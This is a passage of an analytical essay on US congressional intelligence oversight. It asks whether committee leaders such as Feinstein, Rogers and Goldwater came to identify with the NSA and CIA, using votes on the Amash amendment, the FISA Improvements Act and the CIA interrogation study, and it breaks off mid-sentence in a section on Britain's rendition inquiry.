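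The senators were campaigning, since neither had a vote in the House and the only obvious purpose of their statement was to influence people who did. They had a reasonable argument about procedure, because a short debate on a spending bill is a poor way to redesign an intelligence program. But their alternative would have left the matter with committees that had known about the program for seven years and let it continue. Techdirt also describes emergency lobbying by the NSA against the amendment, so the overseers and the agency were making the same case to House members at the same time.

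Rogers spoke against the amendment on the House floor and suggested that Amash was leading the effort to collect Facebook likes. Emptywheel's *Amash-Conyers Fails 205-217* (2013) calls this the only nasty moment of a lively debate. The amendment lost by 205 votes to 217, with Democrats supporting it by 111 to 83 and Republicans opposing it by 134 to 94 (Common Dreams, *US Congress Embraces Both NSA Spying and Endless Wars*, 2013). The House also passed a rival amendment, by 409 votes to 12, that barred the NSA from using the money to target Americans or to store the content of their communications. The Council for a Livable World lists both results. The rival amendment let members vote for privacy without restricting the phone records program, because the records had no content.

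The Amash amendment would have passed if seven members had switched from no to yes. The leaders could therefore have changed the outcome by persuading only a few people, though nobody can say whether they did. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who was not on the intelligence committee, voted no. In a statement from his office, *Congressman Peters' Statement on DoD Privacy Amendments* (2013), he cited the numerous security briefings he had received and said that the tools had saved American lives. The briefings may have persuaded him, or he may have cited them to support a view he already held.

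### The FISA Improvements Act

By September several members had introduced bills on Section 215. Most of the bills would have stopped the NSA from collecting phone records on this scale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NSA Surveillance Leaks* (2013). The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Patrick Leahy of Vermont, wanted to end the collection and said the government had not shown it to be effective. His committee had also received briefings on the program. The Washington Times (2013) reported his remarks and noted that Feinstein's committee would consider its own bill behind closed doors and release the text only afterwards. According to Roll Call, the intelligence committees appeared to be working on milder legislation to head off Leahy's committee and its House counterpart.

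Feinstein and Chambliss wrote the original draft of their committee's bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2013) presented the bill as an increase in privacy protections. The first protection it listed was a ban on the bulk collection of communication records under Section 215 "except under specific procedures and restrictions", an exception that covered the NSA's existing program. The NSA already followed many of those restrictions, such as the need for reasonable suspicion before a search and the five-year limit on keeping records.

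Some parts of the bill were new. The NSA would have had to publish the number of searches each year and how often they led to an FBI investigation. These figures would have been a better test of the program than the list of successes Rogers and Ruppersberger had asked for in June. The bill would have let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to advise it on difficult cases, and it would have required Senate confirmation for the NSA's director and inspector general. Anyone who deliberately accessed the data without authority would have faced up to ten years in prison.

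Feinstein objected to the criticism that her bill would "codify an illegal program". She wrote that it gave the government no new power to collect phone records and narrowed the power it had. This is true only if Section 215 already allowed the program. The committee explained that one clause of the bill prohibits bulk collection and the next "provides authority" for it under certain conditions. Even if a court later decided that Section 215 had never allowed the program, Feinstein's bill would have made it lawful.

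The committee's votes on amendments at the end of October show where the two senators agreed and where they differed:

| Proposal | Feinstein | Chambliss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban bulk collection under Section 215 | No | No | Failed 3–12 |
| Hold more open hearings in 2013 | No | No | Failed 4–11 |
| Remove the limits on how long the NSA could keep the records | No | No | Failed 6–9 |
| Cut the time limit to three years | Yes | No | Failed 7–8 |
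| Publish surveillance court decisions that concern a violation of the Constitution | No | No | Failed 7–8 |
| Give the government's privacy and civil liberties board a larger role | Yes | No | Passed 10–5 |

Both senators wanted to keep the program, but Feinstein voted for a shorter time limit on the records and a larger role for the privacy board, while Chambliss voted against both. She did not simply speak for the NSA, but she voted against the proposal to publish court decisions, and it would have passed with her support. She also said publicly that more should be done to "build public support for privacy protections in place", which suggests she thought the main problem was that people did not understand the program.

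The committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 4 on 31 October. Three of the four opponents, Ron Wyden, Mark Udall and Martin Heinrich, wanted to end bulk collection. The fourth, Tom Coburn, had proposed removing the limits on how long the NSA could keep the records. The bill later died in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *US SB1631* (2013).

### The reasons they gave

Feinstein argued that the program made another attack like September 11 less likely, and that ending it would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe. At least fifteen federal judges had approved it. In seven years of oversight her committee had not found one official who had deliberately broken the rules. She also made her case in a *USA Today* article on 20 October. Days later Snowden attacked the official claim that the NSA's work was not surveillance, apparently in reply to her, according to Information Security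 Buzz's *Senator changes tune, now is "totally opposed" to foreign leader surveillance* (2013). The following month she wrote that the phone records program "is not a surveillance program", because nobody was listening to calls or monitoring individuals. A critic would reply that a list of everyone a person has phoned reveals a great deal about their life.

Rogers had been an Army officer and an FBI agent before he entered Congress, and had sat on the committee for about six years before he became chairman. Five years after the disclosures, he told the CIA's journal that Snowden had exposed programs he had supported in classified settings, and that he then had to defend them in public without revealing anything secret (Usowski and Moore 2018, *Overseeing the Intelligence Community*). He said he took a more public role out of frustration with the press, which in his view reported the agencies'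 failures but never saw their successes. He compared the agencies to firefighters, whom people appreciate only when their own house is burning.

Part of this argument is good. Many people in 2013 wrongly believed that the NSA was using the program to listen to every American's phone calls, and few people outside the executive branch knew enough to correct them with authority. When Rogers did so, he did what the CIA's staff had hoped in 1976 that a well-informed committee would do, and the public benefited. The argument is a weaker defence of his floor speech in July, because Amash's amendment targeted collection that the government had acknowledged.

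Rogers also said that when he became chairman, he told the heads of the agencies he would stand by them if something went wrong and he already knew about it, even if they had made a mistake. "But if I don't know about it, I'm not going to be with you," he told them. He hoped never to issue a subpoena, and said he never had to, because the agencies came to him when something went wrong.

A chairman might make this deal because the agencies know things he cannot find out alone, and a promise of support gives them a reason to tell him. He could also be tough with them. When he thought they were keeping a project from him, he called in one unit after another and read them the law on keeping Congress informed. He said he personally reviewed every drone strike because he publicly supported the strikes and wanted to be able to defend them honestly. In that case, his advocacy gave him a reason to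 check the agencies' work. But the public would hear a chairman defend a program without knowing that he had promised his support in return for being told about it.

The interview is limited evidence because Rogers was talking to a CIA publication about a period he was proud of, and he gave his committee close to an A. His account still suggests a third explanation, alongside identification and deference, that an overseer can support an agency because he agreed to do so in exchange for information.

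### Feinstein and the allied leaders

In October 2013 news organisations reported that the NSA had been monitoring foreign leaders' phones. TIME's *NSA Defender Feinstein Blasts Spying on Allies* put the number of leaders at 35 or more, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. On 28 October Feinstein said she was "totally opposed" to collecting intelligence on the leaders of friendly countries, except during hostilities or in an emergency. In the *Feinstein Statement on Intelligence Collection of Foreign Leaders* (2013), she said that certain surveillance activities had gone on for more than a decade and that her committee "was not satisfactorily informed". She called for a review of all intelligence programs.

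The chairwoman of the Senate committee also said that the White House had told her collection on allies would stop. Just Security's *News Roundup Notes October 29 2013* (2013) reports that a senior official told Politico this was "not accurate". The Los Angeles Times' *White House OKd spying on allies, U.S. intelligence officials say* (2013) reports that intelligence officials insisted the White House had approved the spying. Even after the story was public, the chairwoman had trouble getting a clear account.

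The day after Feinstein's statement, her committee began voting on the FISA Improvements Act. Within four days, she had condemned a program that she said she had not been properly told about and voted to preserve one that she had known about for years. One would expect this behavior if, as critics claim, being given secret access to a program makes overseers defend it.

But the two programs differed in other ways, one of which Feinstein mentioned herself. The phone records program operated under a court order. She also thought it helped to stop terrorists, whereas Merkel was the elected leader of an ally. A senator with no access to secrets could have held both of Feinstein's opinions. However, the program she defended affected millions of Americans and the one she attacked affected a few dozen foreign leaders, so a senator who cared most about her constituents' privacy might have done the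 opposite.

Her own position also differed between the two cases. Her committee had reviewed the phone records program and supported renewing the law behind it, so if the program was a mistake, it was partly the committee's mistake. She had no such stake in the surveillance of Merkel, but its discovery embarrassed her because it showed that the agencies had kept something important from their overseers. Rogers's deal would also predict her anger, since an agency that hides a program has not earned support for it.

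One pair of programs cannot separate these explanations, but it does make it look less likely that Feinstein identified with the NSA. If she had come to see herself as one of the agency's people, she would have looked for a way to excuse the spying on allies, or at least kept quiet. Instead, she attacked it in public while the agency was already in serious trouble. She seems to have been more loyal to a program than to the agency that ran it. A better test would be how she treated a program that her committee had studied closely and come to dislike. Her later fight with the CIA over its interrogation of prisoners is closer to that.

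### How the program ended

Feinstein's bill had a rival from the start. A draft of the U.S. Congress' *USA FREEDOM Act* (2013) is dated 29 October 2013, the day her committee began voting on amendments. The rival bill's full title included the aim of ending "Dragnet-collection".

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the phone records program, although Feinstein had written that there "should be no disagreement" that it was authorised under law. The ruling shows how much the leaders had relied on the surveillance court, whose reasoning outsiders could not challenge until Snowden made the program public. Many judges on that court had concluded that Section 215 did authorise the program, so the ruling does not show that Feinstein had been insincere.

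In June 2015 Congress passed a later version of the USA Freedom Act. The act ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and left the records with the phone companies. Feinstein's committee had considered and rejected that arrangement before and after the leak.

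## Were they changed by access, or is there another explanation?

The leaders of the intelligence committees had access to secrets and defended the phone records program. Access may have led them to identify with the NSA, but at least four other explanations would also fit.

Selection is another possible explanation. Party leaders may have appointed committee members who already supported the agencies. If so, members would have been about as supportive on their first day as they were years later.

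Another possible explanation is that the committee leaders shared responsibility for the program. They had supported it, so an attack on it was partly an attack on them. If this was their reason, we would expect them to have defended what they had approved but not what an agency had hidden from them. We would also expect people who had approved nothing to have found it easier to criticise.

The leaders may also have depended on what the agencies chose to tell them. An overseer who hears about a program mainly from the people who run it can overrate it without feeling any loyalty to them. She will tend to repeat the agency's mistakes, but she should change her mind when she sees better evidence.

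Or the leaders may have defended the agency because they knew more than their critics and were right. If so, most other people who study the same files should reach the same conclusion, whether or not they have any history with the agency.

Unlike the other four explanations, identification predicts that an overseer's support will grow with time spent among the agency's people and extend to the agency as a whole.

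### How the committee voted

The House vote on the Amash amendment, which would have ended the bulk collection, allows a comparison between the House Intelligence Committee and everyone else. The roll call is in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2014* (2013). Liang (2013), in *GOP Intel*, lists the committee's twelve Republicans. Its nine Democrats were Ruppersberger and the eight members listed in the Office of Nancy Pelosi's *Pelosi, Democratic Caucus Approve Key Committee Recommendations*. Matching the names gives this result:

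| | For the amendment | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee Republicans | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| Other Republicans | 94 | 122 | 44% |
| Committee Democrats | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Other Democrats | 109 | 76 | 59% |

House members outside the committee voted 203 to 198 for the amendment, but it failed because the committee's members voted 19 to 2 against it.

Party does not explain the gap, because committee members of both parties were much less likely to support the amendment than their colleagues. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If twelve Republicans were picked at random from those who voted, the chance that all twelve had opposed the amendment would be about one in 700.

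But John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, chose the committee's Republicans, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader, chose its Democrats. Both leaders voted against the amendment. When Pelosi made Ruppersberger the committee's senior Democrat in 2011, she said that giving intelligence professionals "the tools and support to do their jobs" was central to protecting Americans, and she mentioned that he represented the district that houses the NSA (Office of Nancy Pelosi, *Pelosi Announces Democratic Members of the House Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2011). A leader who thinks of the committee this way will tend to appoint supporters of the agencies.

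A leader could also have predicted many members' votes fairly well from their ideology and voting records. LegBranch's *How Can We Explain the Amash Vote to Defund the NSA?* analysed the votes of members who had also served in the previous Congress. Liberals and members far from the centre on either side were more likely to support the amendment. Of the members who had voted for the original Patriot Act in 2001, 65 per cent opposed the amendment, while 85 per cent of those who had voted against the act supported it. This link remained after controlling for ideology and party. LegBranch doubts that the earlier vote caused the later one and treats it as a sign of views that the other measures miss. The analysis did not include committee membership, so it cannot show how much of the committee's gap comes from selection.

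The committee's Democrats allow a rough test of whether time on the committee mattered. Five of the nine who served in 2013 were already members by 2010, according to the Congressional Directory (2009) and a subcommittee list that the House Intelligence Committee published in 2010. Those five opposed the amendment by 4 to 1, and the four who joined later opposed it by 3 to 1. If opposition to the amendment grew steadily with service, the difference would probably be larger, but nine people are too few to rule that out.

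Jim Himes of Connecticut was one of the newcomers. When he joined in February 2013, he said it was more important than ever to balance security with "fundamental civil liberties and core national values" (Office of Jim Himes, 2013). Five months later he voted to keep the program. He had taken no part in the committee's earlier decisions about it, so he had less to defend than Rogers or Ruppersberger did. He may have been persuaded quickly, or he may already have leaned that way.

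Five Democrats who had served on the committee in 2009–10 had left it but were still in the House. Four of them (Alcee Hastings, Anna Eshoo, Rush Holt and John Tierney) voted to end the program, and Adam Smith voted to keep it. The program was running while they were on the committee, so access to its secrets and some responsibility for it did not make the four permanent supporters.

This counts against the strong form of the charge, but it has more than one explanation. Pelosi may have kept the members she thought most supportive of the agencies, or those members may have wanted to stay. Leaving could also have changed people's views. Former members no longer attend the briefings and spend more time with colleagues who distrust the NSA, so any sense of belonging might fade.

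### Separating selection from service

To tell whether members changed their minds or already supported the agencies when they were appointed, a researcher would have to measure support before and after the appointments, both among members and among similar colleagues who never joined. In an invented example, support for a surveillance program rises from 70 per cent before appointment to 80 per cent afterwards among committee members, and from 55 to 57 per cent among comparable non-members over the same period.

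Committee members' support ended up 23 percentage points higher than other people's. Of that gap, 15 points were there before anybody joined the committee, so they reflect selection. Members' support then rose by 10 points, while other people's rose by 2, perhaps because of a terrorist attack that everybody read about. Serving on the committee can therefore explain at most 8 points of the gap.

Even those 8 points would not all come from members identifying with the agency. Some members might have become more supportive because they saw good evidence for the program, heard only the agency's side, or had approved the program and did not want to admit a mistake. The calculation also assumes that, without the appointment, members' support would have risen by the same 2 points as everyone else's. If leaders chose people whose views were already moving towards the agencies, the true effect of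 service would be smaller than 8 points.

In the real vote, 90 per cent of committee members opposed the amendment, against 49 per cent of the rest of the House. This 41-point gap corresponds only to the final gap in the example. To estimate how much of it existed before members joined and how much came from access, a researcher would need each member's earlier record on surveillance, such as votes on previous bills, and the records of colleagues with similar views who never joined.

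### Weak oversight without a change of heart

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, thinks poor intelligence oversight is largely due to Congress itself, because members want to be re-elected and overseeing intelligence does little to help them. This explanation doesn't require the agencies to have won anyone over. *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* draws on her interviews with more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff.

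A senator from Iowa has good reasons to learn about farming. His voters care about it, and farm groups give him information and reward him for using it. Intelligence has few such groups, and members of the intelligence committees can tell voters little about their work. Members also arrive knowing little about intelligence. Only 2 of the 535 members of Congress in 2009–10 had worked for an intelligence agency, while a third or more of armed services committee members typically have military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term.

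Zegart doubts that Congress kept term limits to stop the agencies from co-opting members. She argues that the armed services committees presumably face the same danger, yet Congress never limited service on them. She thinks the limits lasted because they let members move on to committees that did more for their voters. Between 1975 and 2008, only 5 per cent of House Intelligence Committee members served ten years or more, compared with 32 per cent on House Armed Services. Most Intelligence Committee members served four years or less.

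These figures weaken any theory that agencies gradually win members over, at least in the House, because most members left before spending many years among intelligence officials. But members who leave quickly also don't have time to become good at the job.

Zegart's argument explains neglect better than advocacy. A member who gains nothing from intelligence work will skip briefings and leave documents unread, and one committee staffer told Zegart that fewer than half of members came in to read them. But such a member has no obvious reason to campaign for the NSA. Ruppersberger did, because thousands of his voters work in or around the agency. Zegart says that intelligence has no equivalent of Iowa, but his Maryland district comes close, and his defence of the NSA's employees is what one would expect from its congressman.

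Some overseers have also regarded supporting the agencies as part of their job. Zegart quotes a 1996 report in which the House committee said that intelligence has "no natural advocates in the public at large" and could hope for basic support only from the executive branch and its overseers in Congress. Tommy Ross, a former intelligence adviser to Senate majority leader Harry Reid, says that the committees have always both overseen the agencies and explained them to the public (Ross (2018), in *At a Crossroads, Part II*). A chairman who holds this view might defend a program on television out of duty. He could still be too generous to the agency, but he would have brought his view of the job with him or learned it from other overseers, rather than acquired it through secret access.

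The committees have also opposed programs without the public noticing. Zegart reports that the Senate intelligence committee voted twice to kill an expensive satellite program, but the appropriations committees overruled it. The dispute became public only because the intelligence committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, raised it on the Senate floor in 2004. People who judge the intelligence committees by their leaders' public statements will miss such cases and may think the committees more deferential than they are.

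### Relying on the agency's account

Even a diligent member could struggle to find out what a program did. Jane Harman, formerly a senior Democrat on the House committee, compared some briefings to a game of 20 questions. "If you don't ask exactly the right question, you don't get the answer," she said in remarks quoted by Talking Points Memo. Mieke Eoyang, who worked for the House committee from 2007 to 2010, recalled officials answering, "We don't do that under that authority." Such an answer can be true and still mislead a member who doesn't know the agency does the same thing under a different law.

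Staff could not always help. Talking Points Memo found that aides with security clearances usually lacked technical expertise, and vice versa. Ross says that often fewer than ten congressional staff were able to oversee a given issue, and that the committees had to negotiate for information with the agencies they oversaw. Written reports could also lack detail. According to Stanford CIS (2013), Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained in 2013 that the executive branch's report to Congress that year on Section 215 was only "eight sentences" long.

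As early as 1992, Mary Sturtevant, who then worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in an article that its staff were "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee" (quoted in Aftergood, *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, 2013). Few outsiders who knew about intelligence programs wanted to bring information to the committee, so it heard few other points of view.

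This explanation fits the leaders' public claims about foiled plots, which followed the NSA's. Rogers did not think the committee lacked information. He said in the House Intelligence Committee's *HPSCI 2013 Oversight in Review* (2014) that it had "left no stone unturned" in asking the necessary questions, but an overseer cannot easily tell which questions she has failed to ask.

Two senators who relied on the same agencies, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, reached the opposite conclusion. Both were Democrats on the Senate committee. Before the leak, they warned that the government was interpreting the Patriot Act in secret, though they could not say how. Afterward, they disputed official claims about the program's value and cast two of the committee's three votes for banning bulk collection.

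So neither access nor dependence on the agencies compelled members to defend the program. A supporter of the strong form could reply that Wyden and Udall were exceptions, and the vote was a lopsided twelve to three. But their example also shows how much members' existing views mattered, because both were already worried about secret surveillance law. And since they had objected early, they had no approval of their own to defend.

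Their dissent also weakens the claim that anyone who knew the facts would agree with Feinstein. It does not refute that claim, because two people can agree about what a program achieves and disagree about whether that justifies the loss of privacy. FAS's *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance* says the House debate on the Amash amendment was more about values than disputed facts.

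### Staff who came from the agencies

The aides who help members judge an agency's account have often worked for the agencies. *Spooks on the Hill* (Johnson and Wieder, 2017) examined the backgrounds of about 260 people who had worked on the two committees since 2001, leaving out clerks, administrative staff and spokespeople. More than a third had previously worked in intelligence, over 40 of them at the CIA. The true share is probably higher, because the reporters could not establish the background of dozens of others. Eoyang put the share among her colleagues at two-thirds or three-quarters. A former staff director said that "all but a couple" of his professional staff had come from the agencies.

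Eoyang worried about "people getting captured". She said former agency employees had programs and contractors they liked, and some went back to work for an agency after leaving the committee. Aftergood, who writes about government secrecy, makes a similar argument and adds that it is hard to think of a staff member who came to the committee from a career in civil liberties, government accountability or privacy. Some senior staff have also had financial ties to the industry. In 2015 the House committee's new staff director came from a lobbying firm whose clients included Boeing and other intelligence contractors, according to The Intercept's *Lobbyists for Spies Appointed To Oversee Spying*.

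Committees have good reasons to hire these people anyway. They already have clearances, and they understand how the agencies work and whom to ask. Arthur Rizer, a national security expert at the R Street Institute, a conservative think tank, said that they know "where the bodies are buried". A committee that refused to hire them would probably take longer to train its staff and, in the meantime, depend even more on the agencies' briefings. The agriculture committees likewise employ people from agribusiness, and the armed services committees employ veterans.

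Former agency staff do not always side with their old employer. Fred Fleitz, a former CIA analyst, worked for the House committee from 2006 to 2011. He said that in 2009 a CIA official pressed him to go along with the agency's analysis of Iran's nuclear program, and that he was appalled. He recognised the pressure because he knew how an analyst was supposed to work.

Many of these people probably identified with the agencies, but most would have begun to do so before they worked for a committee. If they later gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt, that would mostly be a selection effect. Their sympathy could still influence a senator who had no such background, because she might think an adviser who had spent ten years at the CIA was giving her independent advice.

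### Reviewers who had approved nothing

After the leak, the government gave two groups of outsiders access to the program's secrets. They make a useful comparison because neither group had approved the program.

President Obama appointed the Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies in 2013. Its five members included Geoffrey Stone, a scholar of free speech at the University of Chicago. Stone recalls in *The NSA, the Metadata Program, and the FISC* that Obama told the group at its first meeting to be independent, tough-minded and honest. The members agreed unanimously that phone companies or a private third party should hold the phone records, and that the NSA should need a court order to see them, according to Medill National Security Zone's *Panel member discusses report to White House on NSA data collection* (2014). Stone had not expected them to agree. He was also "shocked"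 by how little use the NSA's phone records program had been, according to Techdirt's *Member Of Intelligence Review Group Tells NSA*.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, went further and recommended ending the telephone records program in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). The board had received classified briefings and documents, but it could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made "a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* quotes this finding, along with the board's view that the program had "only limited value" and lacked a sound legal basis.

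The NSA had strong reason to show these reviewers its best cases, because the future of the program was at stake. The committees therefore probably didn't know of major successes that the reviewers never saw. This makes informed agreement look like a weak explanation for the committees' views on the program's value, though it explains their views on abuse better. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, Stone said his group found no intentional violations of the law by the NSA, only unintentional ones that the agency had reported itself. Feinstein's committee had said much the same.

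Three of the board's five members concluded that the program was unlawful and should end. The two Republicans, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed. Cook also complained that the majority had used all of the permanent staff's time to write its report, which left her unable to respond at similar length. Grassley (2014) asked the board's chairman about this in *Senator Grassley's Questions for the Record*.

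Neither dissenter had any past approval of the program to defend, and neither had spent years on an intelligence committee. Their existing views are a simpler explanation for their votes, especially as the board divided by party. One sign that Brand may have been close to the NSA is that she sent its general counsel a draft of her dissent, according to emails described by emptywheel. Four days before the board published its report, she replied to him that Cook had already made two of the points and that she was trying to keep her statement short. The government withheld the draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether the general counsel influenced it.

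Both reviews fit co-responsibility well, since most of the reviewers had nothing to defend and recommended major changes. But the reviewers differed from the committee leaders in other ways too. They could concentrate on a few surveillance programs, while a senator had seventeen agencies to oversee and many other duties. They began work when the public was already asking whether the program was justified. Obama chose the Review Group during the scandal and asked it to be independent, so selection may have worked in the opposite direction from how it works on the committees. The reviews show that people with access could judge the program harshly, but not which of these differences mattered most.

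Stone at first thought the NSA had run amok, but later called this a "completely wrong impression". "They do what they're told to do," he said. A critic could say he was starting to identify with the agency, but he had also learned that the NSA had not been deliberately breaking the law, which was a good reason to think better of it.

Stone respected the NSA's staff but judged the program separately. Invited to speak at the agency's headquarters, he told the staff that they deserved the public's appreciation but that the NSA should "never, ever, be trusted". In the same remarks, which Lawfare published, he called for stronger oversight by Congress. Stone could go back to teaching law afterwards, whereas a committee chairman who said this would still have to ask the same people for information.

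## When have overseers with secret access turned against a program?

Some leaders of intelligence committees have publicly attacked an agency or one of its programs, even though they would still need the agency's cooperation. These attacks are evidence against the strong form of the charge. Their weight depends on what the overseers had known and said before, and on what changed their minds.

### Goldwater and the harbour mines

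In the early 1980s the CIA supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. In July 1983 the House voted 228–195 to cut off the covert aid, but the Senate Intelligence Committee, chaired by Arizona Republican Barry Goldwater, asked only for a clearer statement of the program's aims. President Reagan signed one that September, after discussing it with Goldwater and other key senators, according to Snider. It said that CIA personnel would take no part in paramilitary activities themselves, and it did not mention overthrowing the Sandinistas. The committee then voted to continue the program. Goldwater had helped settle its terms, so he had a stake in defending it.

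Goldwater was defending the program in April 1984, when the Senate debated giving it more money. A member of his committee said that Reagan had approved the mining of Nicaragua's harbours. Goldwater strongly denied it, because he had never heard of any mining. The next day he found out that the CIA had laid the mines with Reagan's written approval.

On 9 April, Goldwater wrote to the CIA's director, William Casey, "I am pissed off!" *Goldwater Writes CIA Director Scorching Letter* (Goldwater, 1984), a press clipping in the agency's files, gives the text. Goldwater called the mining an act of war and said he had had to apologise to his committee's members for not knowing the facts. He complained that the president wanted senators to back a foreign policy without telling them what it was. He expected the House to reject the extra money, and said he and his allies would not be able "to put up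 much of an argument".

Much of this is Goldwater complaining that the agency he defended had embarrassed him. *Senate rejects mines money for Nicaraguan ports*, a newspaper report from that week, describes him as normally a supporter of the administration. In his letter, Goldwater warns Casey that he will make a public fuss if anything similar happens again, but he does not ask him to end the aid to the contras.

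The Senate voted 84–12 to condemn the mining. Casey protested that he had mentioned the mines at two committee hearings. Goldwater and his Democratic vice chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, replied that if so, he had not drawn enough attention to them. Casey then asked Moynihan what Goldwater's problem was. Moynihan resigned as vice chairman on television, accusing the CIA of a campaign to discredit Goldwater, and returned only after Casey formally apologised. In late May, Goldwater sent Casey a copy of the law on keeping Congress informed and underlined the relevant duty. Casey also agreed to give the committee a paper with each new authorisation, describing the planned activities and their risks.

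Moynihan had turned against the program a year earlier, after a visit to Central America convinced him that the contras meant to overthrow the Sandinistas, which Congress had barred the CIA from helping them do. He wrote to Casey that "we" had worked for six years to restore the intelligence agencies' spirits and self-confidence, "all of which is dissipating in another half-ass jungle war". He seems to have identified with the agencies, and to have opposed the program partly for that reason.

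The committee as a whole did not stay angry for long. In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA from spending money to support the contras. In April 1985 the administration asked to restart the program. The House refused, but the Senate committee was willing. By early 1986 the CIA counted 12 of the committee's 15 members in favour of a new lethal aid program run by the agency.

Snider's account suggests that the members came back for reasons other than Casey's apology. Members and staff had visited Central America and become more convinced that Cuba and the Soviet Union were influencing the Sandinistas. Many of the members had also probably been replaced, because the committee's eight-year limit was about to remove nine or ten of them in 1984, including Goldwater.

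### Feinstein and the interrogation study

Between 2002 and 2009 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and used coercive methods that it called "enhanced interrogation techniques". In *CIA Oversight Report*, Reid (2014) told the Senate that only the two intelligence committees had been able to investigate the program, not the press or other senators. Dianne Feinstein then described how her committee had investigated it.

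She joined the committee in January 2001, but for years the CIA gave details of the program only to the chairman and vice chairman. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, first told the full committee about the techniques on 6 September 2006. The meeting was short, partly because President Bush was due to reveal the prisons publicly later that day. Most members therefore had no chance to object while the program was secret, and had less to defend than they did with the phone records program.

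In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. The committee had not known that the tapes existed. Hayden told members that destroying the tapes had been acceptable, partly because Congress had not asked to see them. He instead offered members the cables that CIA officers had written about the interrogations, calling them a "more than adequate representation of the tapes".

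Chairman Jay Rockefeller and Vice Chairman Kit Bond each sent two of their staff to read the cables. The staff finished in early 2009, after Feinstein had become chairman. She said the cables described brutal, round-the-clock interrogations and gave a "starkly different picture" from Hayden's testimony. They also indicated that, under these methods, the two detainees had not given the kind of intelligence that stops plots. In March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 for a full investigation.

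Feinstein describes the terms of access in her foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The CIA insisted that the committee's staff work in a building the agency leased, and it later searched computers they were using there. A small team read more than six million pages, including cables, emails and internal memos. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation at the same time, so the CIA would not make its employees give interviews. The team relied on interviews that the agency's inspector general and oral history program had already conducted. Bond cited the same investigation when he withdrew the Republicans from the study in 2009.

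The team tested the CIA's main defence of the program, that the techniques had produced information it could not have obtained in any other way. They examined 20 examples that the CIA had cited as successes, including the capture of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and the operation against Osama bin Laden. The committee concluded that the claim was inaccurate, that the CIA had managed the program badly, and that it had given the White House, the Justice Department and Congress inaccurate information about the program. According to Intelligence Community News' *Senate intelligence committee releases report of CIA detention and interrogation program*, the interrogations were "far worse than the CIA represented to policymakers and others".

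If the committee had tested the NSA's list of foiled plots this way before Feinstein vouched for the phone records, it might have discovered how little they had contributed.

The committee approved the study, which ran to more than 6,700 pages, by 9 votes to 6 on 13 December 2012. Feinstein called it the committee's most important oversight work ever, but said it would remain classified for the time being. Two weeks later, she told the Senate that the public did not need more information about surveillance because her committee could read the secret files on its behalf. "We are the public," she said. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Oversight Steps Back from Public Accountability* cites both statements as signs that the committee had lost interest in disclosure. It adds that, according to an official, the committee meant to publish parts of the study within months.

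Publication took two years. The CIA sent its comments in June 2013, the month Feinstein began defending the phone records program. In April 2014 the committee voted to release the summary and findings, by 12 votes to 3 according to Feinstein and 11 to 3 according to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture*. In August the executive branch returned a version with so much blacked out that Feinstein said readers could not follow it. The committee and the executive branch negotiated for four more months, and the summary came out on 9 December with about 7 per cent still blacked out.

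Republican members published a dissent of more than 100 pages the same day. They and several former officials argued that the program had produced much of the information that helped break al-Qaeda's leadership, according to Fortune's *Senate torture report describes CIA interrogation program* (2014). According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), the dissenters also quoted and agreed with John Brennan, who had told Chambliss before becoming the CIA's director that the study was "not objective" and read like a "prosecutor's brief".

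Republicans had supported opening the inquiry in 2009, when the evidence consisted mainly of cables that staff from both parties had read. Most of the committee's later disagreement followed party lines. The Republicans may have been less persuaded because their own staff had not done the reading for the inquiry, or because the program began under a Republican president. The program was also easier for Feinstein to attack because the CIA no longer used the techniques, which President Obama had banned two months before the inquiry began.

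Even so, she fought the agency for years over a report that embarrassed it, though she never turned against the CIA itself. She told the Senate that her comments were "not a condemnation of the CIA as a whole", and that the committee was proud of the agency's law-abiding employees and would always support them. These remarks are consistent with her identifying with the CIA.

### The British committee and rendition

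Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. It oversees MI5, the foreign intelligence service SIS (also called MI6) and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. In the 2000s it investigated whether these agencies had helped the United States with rendition, the transfer of prisoners from one country to another without the normal legal process.

For *Rendition* (2007), members of the Intelligence and Security Committee questioned ministers and the heads of the agencies. They also spoke to campaign groups such as Liberty, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Agencies and Rendition* (2007). The committee found "no evidence that the UK Agencies were complicit" in any extraordinary rendition, as quoted in *Rendition whitewash is applied* by the blogger septicisle1 (2007).

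The committee found fault mainly with the Americans. Statewatch's *UK-USA* (2007) calls the report damning and describes the case of Bisher al-Rawi and Jamil el-Banna. British agencies had sent the United States information about the two men on condition that it took no action. The Americans ignored the condition, and the men were arrested and rendered. JURIST's *No evidence of direct UK involvement in US renditions* (2007) adds that the committee found "inadvertent" British help in one case and wanted ministers to approve such requests in future.

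Eleven years later the committee reached a much harsher verdict in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018). It had found:

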